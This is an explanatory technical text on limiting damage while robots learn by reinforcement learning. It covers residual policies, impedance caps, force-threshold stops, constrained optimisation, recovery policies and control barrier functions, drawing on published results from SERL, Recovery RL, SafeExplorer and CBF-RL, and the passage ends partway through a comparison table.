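A policy can adjust a ready-made movement instead of producing the whole movement itself. Walking repeats, so engineers can write a trajectory generator that moves each leg through a smooth cycle, such as q(t) = c + A sin(2πft), where q is a joint's target angle, c the centre of its swing, A how far it swings to either side and f the number of steps per second. The policy adjusts A and f, and may add a small correction for balance. Even a poor policy then produces something like a step instead of a twitch, as long as the software also prevents sudden jumps in A and f.

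Ibarz and colleagues used this approach on Minitaur, their four-legged robot. They found it needed less tuning than penalising jerky or wasteful gaits through the reward, and considered the resulting policies safe enough to train directly on the robot. The approach addresses a weakness of free exploration, which can settle on a gait that earns a high reward but shakes the robot. Raffin also starts with simple oscillators for a four-legged robot, then adds learned feedback to make walking more robust.

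A residual policy extends the idea to tasks without a repeating cycle. A trusted controller b produces a command for each state, and the policy π adds a limited correction:

a(s) = b(s) + kπ(s), with π(s) between −1 and 1

The constant k limits how far the robot can depart from the trusted command. For example, if an existing controller brings a plug to within 2 mm of its socket, a k of 3 mm lets the robot learn the final alignment but keeps it from swinging across the table. Random noise can still make the correction jerky, but the correction can't jump by more than 2k. For the robot neck, Raffin takes part of the command from a model fitted to data, so reinforcement learning has less to learn.

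The trusted controller also limits what the policy can learn. If the controller steers the robot to the wrong side of an obstacle, a 3 mm correction won't get the robot around it. A small correction also doesn't guarantee a small force. Once the plug is touching a rigid surface, moving the target 3 mm further in can make a controller with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre push with 30 newtons.

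### Relaxing the limits as the policy improves

Most of the dangerous commands come early, so a laboratory can begin with tight restrictions and relax them later. Meijdam tested this on a simulated Leo. Both a low-pass filter and the restriction to neighbouring voltages could increase the predicted time between gear failures by a factor of 108 without a clear loss of learning performance. Stronger restrictions generally made the final walking worse, but lifting them after the exploratory phase reduced this loss. The prediction covers gear fatigue from random motion, not damage from falls. Koryakovskiy and colleagues report that Meijdam also found that limiting command changes made gears last longer on a real motor of the same type.

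Liu and colleagues apply a similar schedule to robot arms. A person first demonstrates the task once, keeping a safe distance from obstacles. During training, the software compares the hand's position with a section of the demonstration that moves forward as the attempt proceeds. If the hand strays more than 2 cm, a motion planner steers it back to within 0.5 cm of the path, unless that would mean going backwards. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten corrections, the software turns them off permanently. Liu and colleagues do this because the demonstration may not be the best solution, and constant correction would stop the policy from finding a better one.

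After eight minutes of training, this method inserted a USB plug and a power plug in 50 out of 50 tests each. An existing method that started from 20 demonstrations but had no automatic corrections inserted the USB plug 20 times and the power plug 0 times. Guidance can therefore speed up learning as well as restrict it, at least when the objects stay in the same place, as they did in this comparison. But these figures count only successful insertions, and a plug can go in after hitting the socket hard many times. The demonstrated path itself leads into contact near the socket, and there a limit on position does little to limit how hard the arm pushes.

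## Limiting the force of contact

When a task requires contact, engineers can limit the robot's force in the low-level controller or use a force sensor to stop the arm when it pushes too hard. These methods fail in different situations, so a robot that practises hard contact benefits from both.

### A spring with a limited stretch

Impedance control makes the robot's hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. In each direction, the controller calculates

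F = K(x_target − x) − Dv

where F is the force the motors apply at the hand, x is the hand's position and v its velocity. The stiffness K sets how strongly the spring pulls, and the damping D resists movement so that the hand doesn't oscillate. This gives the arm compliance through software.

When an obstacle holds the hand still, v is zero and the force is the stiffness times the distance to the target. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre (N/m), a target 10 cm inside a table produces a force of 100 newtons. Lowering the stiffness to 200 N/m would reduce this to 20 newtons but also make the arm less accurate. If friction resists with 5 newtons, the hand stops 25 mm short of its target instead of 5 mm.

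*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an arm that learns to insert a component into a circuit board. A very stiff controller might bend the pins, and a very soft one might not move the component into place quickly. The software keeps the controller stiff but caps the distance between the target and the hand's actual position. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a 2 cm cap, the steady force can't exceed 20 newtons, however far into the table the policy places its target.

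The controller applies the cap 1,000 times a second, while the policy sends only ten commands a second. In free space, the controller moves the capped target ahead of the hand 100 times during each command, so the hand can travel much further than the cap. When the hand hits a table and stops, the capped target stops too. Even a 0.1 mm cap would let the hand move up to 1 cm per command, if the small force it allows can move the arm fast enough.

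Capping the policy's own commands would also limit the force, but it would slow learning badly. Luo and colleagues explain that a fragile circuit board may require a cap of a few micrometres. A policy limited to such small movements would need a huge number of steps just to reach the board.

Luo and colleagues' controller logs show that the cap holds back the target when the arm is told to push into a hard surface, but doesn't affect fast movement through the air. The circuit-board policy succeeded in all 100 tests after 20 minutes of training. Luo and colleagues call the cap crucial for learning such tasks. Their results support the claim that learning works well with the cap, but they didn't compare the number of bent pins with and without it.

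*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a later system from Berkeley. It keeps the cap for tasks such as fitting computer memory and assembling a shelf, but drops it for two fast tasks: knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and flipping an object in a pan. In these two tasks, the policy directly commands a wrench, the combined force and torque at the hand. Without a target position, there is no distance to cap, and even a modest force can build up a lot of speed. If the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, a steady 20 newtons adds about 0.67 metres per second in the tenth of a second before the next command.

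### Why speed needs its own limit

The 20-newton limit applies once the hand has come to rest against something. At the moment of impact, the surface also has to stop the arm's moving mass. If the surface acts as a spring of stiffness k and absorbs all the arm's kinetic energy, then ½mv² = ½kd², where m is the effective mass at the hand and d is how far the surface gives way. The peak force, kd, is therefore

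F_peak = v√(mk)

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits a surface with a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre at 0.5 metres per second. The surface compresses by 5 mm and the force peaks near 150 newtons, more than seven times the steady limit. The capped controller can reach this speed because, with a damping of 40 newton-seconds per metre, the spring's 20 newtons balance the damping at 0.5 metres per second. If the motors kept pushing with 20 newtons during the impact, the peak would rise to about 170 newtons.

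The hand would have to approach at less than 7 cm per second to keep the impact itself below 20 newtons. That speed is tolerable for the last few centimetres before a socket but very slow for crossing a table. Halving the speed halves the peak force, while halving the effective mass reduces it by only 29%. Padding that made the surface ten times softer would reduce the peak to 47 newtons.

The effective mass includes the reflected inertia of the motors, so a highly geared arm hits harder than its weight suggests. Software can somewhat change how heavy an arm feels, but this generally requires measuring the contact force, and the impact is already under way by the time a measurement arrives.

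Even without an impact, the cap doesn't always keep the force within 20 newtons. SERL's damping responds to changes in the distance between target and hand, and Luo and colleagues give an upper bound of KΔ + 2DΔf, where Δ is the cap and f is the controller's frequency. With the numbers above, the second term alone is 1,600 newtons. This bound is very pessimistic, because the force would reach it only if the distance swung from one limit to the other within a thousandth of a second. An arm can't move that fast, but a target can jump, so SERL smooths the target before applying the cap.

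### Humanoid's safeguards

*KinetIQ Ascend*, from the London company Humanoid, describes a wider set of safeguards on robots that do heavier work. The company uses reinforcement learning to improve VLAs on two-armed robots that lift totes and move steel bearing rings. The robots practise around the clock, and the company says collisions and large forces are routine.

Humanoid relies first on active compliance, in which the controller lets the arm yield to unexpected contact. But once a yielding joint reaches the end of its travel, the force passes straight into the robot's structure and can overload it. A stiffer arm would stay further from the ends of its travel but absorb less of the force. Tuning the stiffness for each task would protect the robot only in situations the engineers had anticipated.

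Humanoid therefore added what it calls "a pain-like reflex", a stop that works independently of the compliant controller. Software monitors the force and torque at the wrist and halts the robot as soon as the force crosses a threshold. It then replays the latest commands in reverse, quickly pulling the arm back the way it came.

The retreat matters because halting can leave the arm pressing against whatever it hit. If the software froze the target position 2 cm inside a table, a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m would keep pushing with 20 newtons. Retracing the path is a sensible default because the arm has just passed through that space and the software doesn't have to plan a new route. It could still fail if something has fallen into the path or the gripper has hooked onto an object.

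A stop also ends the episode, so the policy can no longer earn the reward for completing the task. This discourages movements that lead to excessive force, even though Humanoid gives small penalties only for errors such as a bad grasp and has no separate penalty for force. Humanoid reports that stops became less and less frequent over a training run. Copying demonstrations doesn't teach the robot to avoid excessive force in this way, because it never experiences the consequences of pushing too hard.

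This incentive depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose an engineer gave 10 points for success but subtracted a point for every second, to encourage speed. With 20 seconds of work left, a policy that finished the task would lose 10 points overall, while one that hit the table hard enough to end the episode would lose none. Humanoid avoids this problem by making later rewards count for less, so the policy gains by finishing quickly but never by ending the episode before it succeeds.

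All of this comes from Humanoid, which gives neither the force threshold nor the number of broken parts. The trade press offers no independent check. The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) attributes the training results to the company and doesn't discuss the force safeguards. The falling number of stops is good evidence that the policy crossed the threshold less often, but it doesn't show how many hard contacts remained just below the threshold. Humanoid also found that changes in conditions can look like learning. In one run, the score of an unchanged policy rose as much as that of the policy in training. The decline in stops would therefore be more convincing if it were compared with the number of stops under an unchanged policy.

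### Choosing the threshold

A low force threshold can interrupt useful work. A wrist sensor registers the weight of whatever the robot holds as well as the force of contact. A 3 kg object held still produces a reading of about 29 newtons, so a 30-newton threshold would stop the robot at a slight upward acceleration unless the software subtracted the load. Some tasks, such as opening a sticky drawer, also need considerable force.

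In *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs in simulation on eight tasks that involve contact, including inserting a peg and opening a drawer. They stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure when the force exceeded 30 newtons in three consecutive readings. Under this rule, the VLAs succeeded in an average of only 9.86% of attempts and always failed at some tasks. These models command positions without regulating force, so they may well have pushed too hard. But a single threshold for every task can't distinguish a force that would break a plug from one that a drawer would easily withstand.

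Requiring three readings filters out brief spikes from sensor noise but delays the stop by two sampling intervals, which is 2 milliseconds at 1,000 readings a second and 100 milliseconds at 20. In the impact calculated above, the force passes 30 newtons after 2 milliseconds and peaks after about 16. The faster sensor would trigger a stop at around 5 milliseconds, when the force is already about 70 newtons and the arm still has more than three quarters of its kinetic energy. The slower sensor would trigger a stop long after the peak. Even a fast stop therefore does more to prevent continued pressing than to reduce the force of the initial impact.

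Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct safety decision can come too late when events unfold in milliseconds. This is a strong reason to put the force check in the fast controller instead of in a large model that produces a few outputs a second.

Luo and colleagues chose SERL's position cap over a force sensor partly because force sensors can be noisy and hard to calibrate. They also point out that a threshold alone doesn't determine how the robot should move to stay within the limit and keep learning. One solution is Humanoid's combination of reverse replay and ending the episode early. A wrist sensor can't detect a collision at the elbow, because that force never passes through the wrist, so a robot in a crowded workspace also needs to monitor its joint torques or motor currents.

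### Damage from pressing and repeated impacts

A force below the threshold can still cause damage if it continues or recurs. A robot capped at 20 newtons could press against a jammed drawer all night and overheat a motor, as in the Open Ant's stall test. Small impacts also add up, like the self-collisions described earlier.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, looked for such behaviour by deliberately creating situations in which VLAs would fail. They added an object to a simulated scene, or moved one, and adjusted its position up to ten times until the policy did something unsafe. To detect harm that accumulates, they counted an episode as unsafe when

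φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_T > η

where φₜ is 1 if a specified event occurs at step t and 0 otherwise, and η is the permitted number of events.

One robot tried to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the open bottom drawer blocked its way. It hardly moved, but kept pushing with more than 100 newtons of force. Another robot, told to push a plate, kept pressing against the tabletop, also with more than 100 newtons, over repeated attempts. A third struggled to grasp a packet of cream cheese and hit the table more than three times.

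The researchers built six scenarios of this kind that could damage the robot, and tested six VLAs ten times on each. The share of unsafe trials ranged from 62% for OpenVLA, the weakest model at ordinary tasks, to 97% for π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The models completed the task in only 3% to 37% of trials, so they often pressed without completing it.

These figures come from scenes chosen to provoke failure, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. In the unaltered scenes, π0 violated a safety rule in 0.5% of trials. Users can also change the force check's default threshold of 100 newtons, and crossing it in simulation doesn't show that a real part would break. The team's tests on a physical arm involved knives and cups rather than sustained pressing.

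Still, a simple software check could help in cases like the blocked drawer by ending an episode if the hand pushes for several seconds without moving, even when the force stays below the emergency threshold. Software can also count impacts across episodes, since a robot that hits the table once per attempt may do so thousands of times in a week. The right limits depend on the hardware, so a laboratory would have to set them from motor temperatures and its own repair records.

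### Letting a VLA choose the stiffness

Most VLAs command only movement and leave the arm's stiffness fixed. This is awkward for tasks such as wiping a whiteboard, where the arm has to be stiff along the board to follow the wiping path but soft perpendicular to it, so that a small position error doesn't produce a large force.

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CompVLA*, built a VLA that also predicts the stiffness in each direction and how far to shift the target into the surface. The shift produces the pressing force, so pressing with 10 N at a stiffness of 500 N/m requires a 2 cm shift. The model learned to predict both from 100 human-controlled demonstrations per task, recorded with a force sensor at the wrist, and doesn't need the sensor's readings after training.

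On a real arm, the researchers compared it with π0 and with ForceVLA, which takes force readings as input but commands only positions. They tested each model on each task in three rounds of 20 attempts. The table shows average success, which for the whiteboard task is the share of letters erased.

| Task | π0 | ForceVLA | CompVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a whiteboard | 17.8% | 68.1% | 92.9% |
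| Tipping a box | 31.7% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| Pressing a cup dispenser's button | 45.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 80.0% | 45.0% | 76.7% |

Some of the position-only policies pressed into the whiteboard until the arm's built-in safety stop ended the attempt. This is better evidence of harmful pressing than a simulation can give, although the attempts ended before they could show what would have broken. CompVLA did worse at the cup dispenser mainly because it had trouble reaching the small button, and a well-chosen stiffness can't correct a large error in aim.

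The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of variable stiffness, because the other models ran at the highest stiffness that CompVLA could use. Kim and colleagues also tested their own model with a moderate fixed stiffness of 500 N/m, which lowered its success at tipping the box from 70% to 40%. That test is fairer, but the difference is only three successes in ten attempts.

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* lets the original VLA control the arm's movement and uses a separate vision-language model to set its stiffness. The second model uses camera images, the instruction and force readings to judge whether the arm is moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating. It generally chooses a high stiffness for free movement and a low one for contact. On a real arm, Zhang and colleagues used 400 to 600 N/m for wiping a whiteboard and 800 to 1,000 N/m for pushing a 3 kg box. In their simulated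 tests with the 30-newton limit, the average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, so the robot still failed most of the time.

A large model can prepare an arm for predictable contact, but it is too slow to react to a collision. *OmniVIC* (2025) describes a similar system that sets the stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m using camera images processed about once a second. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a metre in that time. Zhang and colleagues deal with this delay by letting the 1,000-hertz controller cut the chosen stiffness to as little as a fifth of its value when the measured force gets too high, so the arm can also respond to unexpected contact.

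Variable stiffness also changes how much force the position cap allows. A 2 cm cap allows 20 newtons at 1,000 N/m but only 6 newtons at 300 N/m. If the policy can choose the stiffness, the controller should cap the product of stiffness and distance. Otherwise, an exploring policy could raise the force by stiffening the arm. CompVLA learned from demonstrations, so its results don't show how safely a policy could learn suitable stiffnesses by trial and error.

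### Limits for hardware and limits for people

A robot's gearbox may tolerate an impact that would break a person's finger, and the pins on a circuit board may bend under a force that a person would barely notice. The 30-newton limit in *CompliantVLA-adaptor* and the 100-newton default in *RedVLA* are experimental settings for detecting possible damage. Neither value establishes that contact with a person would be safe.

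The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses human contact separately in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The specification gives force and pressure limits for different parts of the body, and distinguishes clamping a body part from striking it briefly. Pressure matters because 20 newtons spread over a soft pad may be harmless, while the same force on the tip of a screwdriver can pierce skin.

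Protection for people also has to keep working when a component fails. ISO's safety standards for industrial robots therefore set reliability requirements for safety functions, and an ordinary script on a laboratory computer wouldn't meet them. One of Humanoid's tasks is handing items to a person, but the company presents its wrist threshold as protection against mechanical overload. A threshold chosen for that could be far too high to protect the person's hand.

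## Detecting danger and taking over from the policy

Fixed limits apply the same rule whether a robot is standing firmly or about to fall, but laboratories can also use protections that respond to the robot's situation. They can lower the reward for dangerous behaviour, hand control to a recovery policy (a second policy that brings the robot back to a safe state), or add a safety filter, which checks each command and changes any that would break a limit.

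### Penalties and limits on average cost

The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot does something forbidden, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose completing a task adds 10 points and each collision subtracts 1. A collision then increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot may learn to stay still.

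A constrained Markov decision process lets the engineer set a limit on the damage instead of a price for it. The policy should

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes, cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the limit. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, a d of 0.05 allows one fall in 20 episodes when γ is 1. A smaller γ can allow far more, because later falls count for less. At γ = 0.9, for example, a fall at step 20 adds only about 0.12 to the cost.

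Programs usually enforce a limit d on the expected cost C with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty. The program alternates between updating the policy to increase R − λ(C − d), where R is the expected reward, and replacing λ with λ + η(C − d), where η is a small step size and λ is kept from dropping below zero. The penalty therefore grows while the expected cost is above the limit and shrinks once it is below.

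This permits violations during learning for two reasons. The limit applies to an average, so even with γ = 1, a policy that exactly met a limit of 0.05 would still fall about 500 times in 10,000 episodes. The program also has to estimate C from experience, and it raises the penalty only after the robot has fallen too often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that violations are especially common at the start, when the policy explores at random.

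In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in simulation with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update of the policy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that moves only in a vertical plane, the two methods averaged 9 and 17 falls over a whole training run, against 3,899 for ordinary PPO. But on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, CPO ended up at 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its limit, and fell more than twice as often as PPO, which had no limit. Putting a constraint in the objective evidently does not guarantee that the algorithm will find a policy that meets it.

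### Learning to predict danger

A program can instead predict a violation and intervene before it happens. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a neural network called a safety critic to estimate how likely a command is to lead to a violation. The critic learns from the relation

qₜ = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γᵣ · E[qₜ₊₁]

where qₜ is the estimated danger and cₜ is 1 if the robot is already violating a limit and 0 otherwise. With γᵣ = 1, q would be the probability of ever violating the limit. A smaller γᵣ makes distant violations count for less. If q exceeds a threshold for the command that the policy proposes, the recovery policy acts instead. It has learned to choose commands that lower q.

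The team tested this on a da Vinci research arm, an expensive and delicate surgical robot. The policy's only input was images from an overhead camera. It had to bring the tip of the arm within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The team set γᵣ to 0.55 and the threshold to 0.05. Since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, a correct critic would trigger the recovery policy no more than five commands before a certain collision. A larger γᵣ gives earlier warning, but if it is too large, the estimated danger spreads so widely that the critic's estimates hardly distinguish safe positions from unsafe ones.

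In tests on the arm, with three runs per method, *Recovery RL* achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. A higher success rate also raises this ratio, so the result doesn't imply a third as many collisions. One of the other methods used the same critic with a Lagrange multiplier instead of a takeover, which suggests that the takeover itself helped.

The critic needs examples of violations before it can predict them. For the surgical arm, the team recorded 6,000 steps by steering it towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 were violations. Causing violations on purpose is reasonable with plastic obstacles and a person supervising, but less so when the robot could fall down stairs. Old failure logs or a simulator, perhaps one learned from video, could supply the examples instead. In a simulated task of pulling one block from a group without toppling the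 others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough. Skipping this preparation made the results much worse.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was active when violations occurred. On the surgical arm it was inactive, so the critic had missed the danger. In the simulated block task it was active in more than 95% of violations, so either the warning came too late or the recovery policy wasn't good enough to prevent the violation. More examples of danger would help when the critic misses it. If the recovery policy takes over but fails, the robot needs a better one or could stop and call a person.

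A related method, Leave No Trace, predicts whether the robot can still return to its starting state, which also helps ensure the robot can begin another episode.

### A recovery policy for a walking robot

At Google, Yang and colleagues replaced the learned critic with hand-written limits on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12.7 kg. The recovery policy took over when the robot's body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, rolled or pitched by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. The robot can still recover after crossing these limits.

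If control returned to the learning policy as soon as the robot was back within the limits, control could keep switching between the two policies. The method therefore uses an approximate physical model to predict the states the learning policy would lead to, and returns control only if none of them would trigger another takeover. In simulation, it usually predicted ten steps (0.16 seconds) ahead. This took too much computing on the real robot, so the recovery policy kept control for one second instead. The hardware results are thus evidence for the limits and the recovery policy, but not for the prediction.

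The robot learned three skills. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), Google's own account of the work, gives the fall count for two-legged balance.

| Skill | Training on the robot | Falls | Recovery policy's share of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
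| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at first | Feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% closer than usual |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes, after simulation | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four hops on two legs |

These are among the best hardware results for any takeover method, but they depended on a lot of prior engineering. For the recovery policy on the real robot, the team used a conventional controller that plans with a physical model, and they had tuned it in simulation. It worked better than a neural network trained for the same job. The learning policy chose only features of the gait, such as step frequency and foot placement, while a similar controller set the motor torques. The team had also adjusted the takeover limits by running a random policy on the real robot. In the balancing task, the recovery policy still controlled about two thirds of the steps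 at the end, so the low number of falls is weak evidence of how safe the learned skill was on its own.

On the real robot, the team couldn't compare its method's falls with those of unprotected methods, because those fell before completing the ten episodes needed for a single update. The team instead compared its method with *Recovery RL* while the robot learned to walk with its feet close together. Neither method fell during the first ten episodes, but the recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps under *Recovery RL* and only 6.8% under the team's hand-written limits. Frequent takeovers keep the robot safe but slow its learning, because they leave it less time to act on the policy it is learning. *Recovery RL* took over so often because its critic had learned from a simulated policy that tried to fall, and greatly overestimated the danger from one that didn't.

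The same tradeoff appears within Yang and colleagues' method. In simulation, halving the permitted sideways speed and roll rate reduced the average number of falls from 335 to 275 but cut the final reward from 1,575 to 677. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of ten reduced falls to 204 and lowered the reward only to 1,433. The results varied a lot between the five runs, but predicting the next third of a second seems to work better than tightening the limits.

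### How takeovers bias learning

A takeover also changes the data the policy learns from. Suppose the policy tips the robot forward and the recovery policy puts out a foot to catch it. If the program records the catching step as the policy's own, it adjusts the policy using an action the policy never chose. If the program records only the recovery policy's actions, the policy may keep proposing the same bad command because it never learns what that command leads to.

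*Recovery RL* records the task policy's proposed command together with what happened after the takeover, so the recovery policy becomes part of the task policy's environment. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded at the simulated block task. Yang and colleagues do the same, and also subtract 1 from the reward for every step under the recovery policy to discourage takeovers.

Relabelling suits algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions. PPO and similar algorithms assume that the current policy produced every recorded command, and relabelled commands violate this assumption. A common correction weights each command by the ratio of its probability under the two policies. But a recovery policy that always gives the same command in the same state has no probability density, so this ratio can't be calculated.

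Daneshmand and colleagues solve this by leaving the recovery steps out of the policy's update. For an episode with total reward R, the estimated direction of improvement is

R · Σ mₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where mₜ is 1 when the learning policy acted and 0 when the recovery policy did. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that would make the policy's action more likely. The rewards during a takeover still count towards R, so the policy learns from the consequences of causing one. The researchers prove that on average this gives the correct direction for the two policies working together.

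The correction doesn't teach the policy what to do near the edge of the safe region, so *SafeExplorer* also trains it to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from takeovers that ended with the robot back in safety. This mattered most on Ant, a standard simulated four-legged robot whose recovery policy succeeded only 70 to 91% of the time. All ten runs with this copying reached the target score, compared with at most two out of ten for versions without this restriction on copying.

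The table gives the average number of falls in a full training run.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| *Recovery RL*'s relabelling, used with PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Yang and colleagues' relabelling and penalty, used with PPO | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
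| *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The comparison isolates how each method handles takeover data. It is not a fair test of *Recovery RL* as a whole, because that method normally uses a different learning algorithm and a learned danger estimate.

All these results come from simulation, and training with *SafeExplorer* on a real robot would still be hard. Its 16 million training steps on the Go1 would take about 89 hours at 50 commands a second, with roughly nine falls an hour. The 21-fold to 255-fold reductions in falls relative to PPO also exclude the falls needed to train the recovery policy. When the researchers counted those, the reductions shrank to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, 2.8-fold on the Go1 and 2-fold on Ant. A laboratory could train the recovery policy in a simulator or reuse it for several skills.

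A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated walker, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO and stopped the robot from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

### Keeping a robot behind a boundary

A control barrier function can stop a dangerous command without any examples of failure. The engineer writes a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a hand near a wall, h can be the distance between them. The filter then requires

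dh/dt ≥ −a · h(x)

where a is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If h starts at h₀, it can't fall below h₀e^(−at), which never reaches zero.

Suppose the hand is 5 cm from the wall and a is 2 per second. The filter caps the hand's speed towards the wall at 2 × 5 = 10 cm per second. At 1 cm from the wall, the cap is 2 cm per second. If the hand always moves as fast as the filter allows, it will be 0.7 cm from the wall after one second and keep slowing down.

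The filter changes the command as little as possible. It computes the velocity v that minimises |v − v_policy|² while meeting the condition above. If the policy's command is 0.3 metres per second towards the wall and 0.2 along it, the filter reduces the first to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. It doesn't interfere when the hand is moving away from the wall. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) showed how to combine such conditions with a performance goal in one small optimisation problem, which a computer can solve while the machine is moving.

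Unlike a fixed speed limit, this filter lets the hand move faster when it is farther from the wall. In the earlier impact example, the hand had to approach at less than 7 cm per second to keep the force of impact below 20 newtons. The filter slows the hand to that speed 3.5 cm before the wall, but allows 1 metre per second when the wall is half a metre away. However, a barrier based on distance also prevents contact. For a plug and socket, the engineer would have to leave the socket out of the barrier and rely on force limits there.

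### What breaks the guarantee

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the robot knows its distance and carries out the filtered command immediately. Real robots do neither perfectly.

Delay makes the filter act on an old distance. Suppose the hand starts from rest 5 cm from the wall and each command takes effect half a second after the measurement it is based on. For the first half second, the filter keeps allowing 10 cm per second, so the hand travels the 5 cm and hits the wall. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would still hit the wall, but at about 4.5 cm per second. Even without this delay, a large value of a can cause the same problem if commands are infrequent. With a = 20 per second and ten commands a second, the filter would allow 1 metre per second from 5 cm away, and the hand would reach the wall halfway through the first command.

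One remedy for delay is to predict the robot's state when the command takes effect and apply the safety filter to that state. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that this works if the prediction is accurate. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that the prediction requires accurate knowledge of the delay and the robot's dynamics, and adds a safety margin for errors.

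Inertia prevents the robot from slowing down instantly. If a is 10 per second and the hand approaches the wall at 0.5 metres per second, the filter first intervenes 5 cm from the wall. To follow the falling speed cap, the arm would have to brake at a times its speed, or 5 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 6.25 cm to stop and hits the wall at about 0.22 metres per second. With a = 2, the filter intervenes at 25 cm and the arm needs to brake at only 1 metre per second squared, which it can do.

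*Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general condition. The robot's velocity error must start small enough and shrink at a rate faster than *a*. In a simulation of a robot avoiding two obstacles, *a* values of 0.1 and 0.2 per second were safe, while 0.5 and 1 were not. The researchers also ran the method on a real drone and a four-legged robot. A smaller *a* is safer but keeps the robot further from obstacles, so it may never reach objects close to them.

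Engineers often don't know how quickly a commercial robot corrects its velocity. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, estimate this rate from recorded movements of a UR5e arm and use it to choose the parameter *a*. Because the sample is finite, their guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

A wrong distance estimate causes a simpler failure. If the camera places the wall 3 cm too far away, the filter still lets the hand move at 6 cm per second when it touches the wall. Subtracting 3 cm from every measurement would fix this, but it would keep the hand further away than necessary whenever the camera is right. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built the possible error into the condition and tested the method on a Segway that located itself with a stereo camera.

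Extra caution can also cause problems. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a more robust condition keeps the system safe when measurement errors are small, but that setting its safety terms too high makes the commands fluctuate drastically. A filter tuned this way could bring back the rapid reversals that wear out gears. Safety margins also don't help with objects that the sensors fail to detect.

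### Training with a filter and running without one

A policy can come to depend on its filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on but only 38.7% with it off, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained without any protection. The filter had prevented the collisions from which the policy would have learned to steer around obstacles.

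*CBF-RL* addresses this by keeping the filter during training and also lowering the reward whenever the filter changes a command. With the filter removed after training, the policy succeeded in 92.7% of layouts. A policy trained with the reward change alone reached 91.9%, so the reward change accounts for most of the improvement. The filter mainly reduced violations during training and sped up learning. It also seemed to help when the team added random disturbances to the robot's movement, where the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of layouts and the reward change alone in 87.6%.

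The team then trained walking policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter hard to use on hardware. The robot steered around obstacles even when the velocity command would have taken it into them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm steps, where a policy trained without the barrier terms made it catch its feet and stumble. *CBF-RL* gives no success rate for repeated trials on the robot. Because all the learning took place in simulation, the experiments also don't test whether a filter can protect a real humanoid while it learns.

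### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What the engineer must know | Early in learning | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or limit on average cost | What counts as a violation, and how many are acceptable | The robot commits violations and learns from them | Tested on the surgical arm, with fewer successes per violation than *Recovery RL* |
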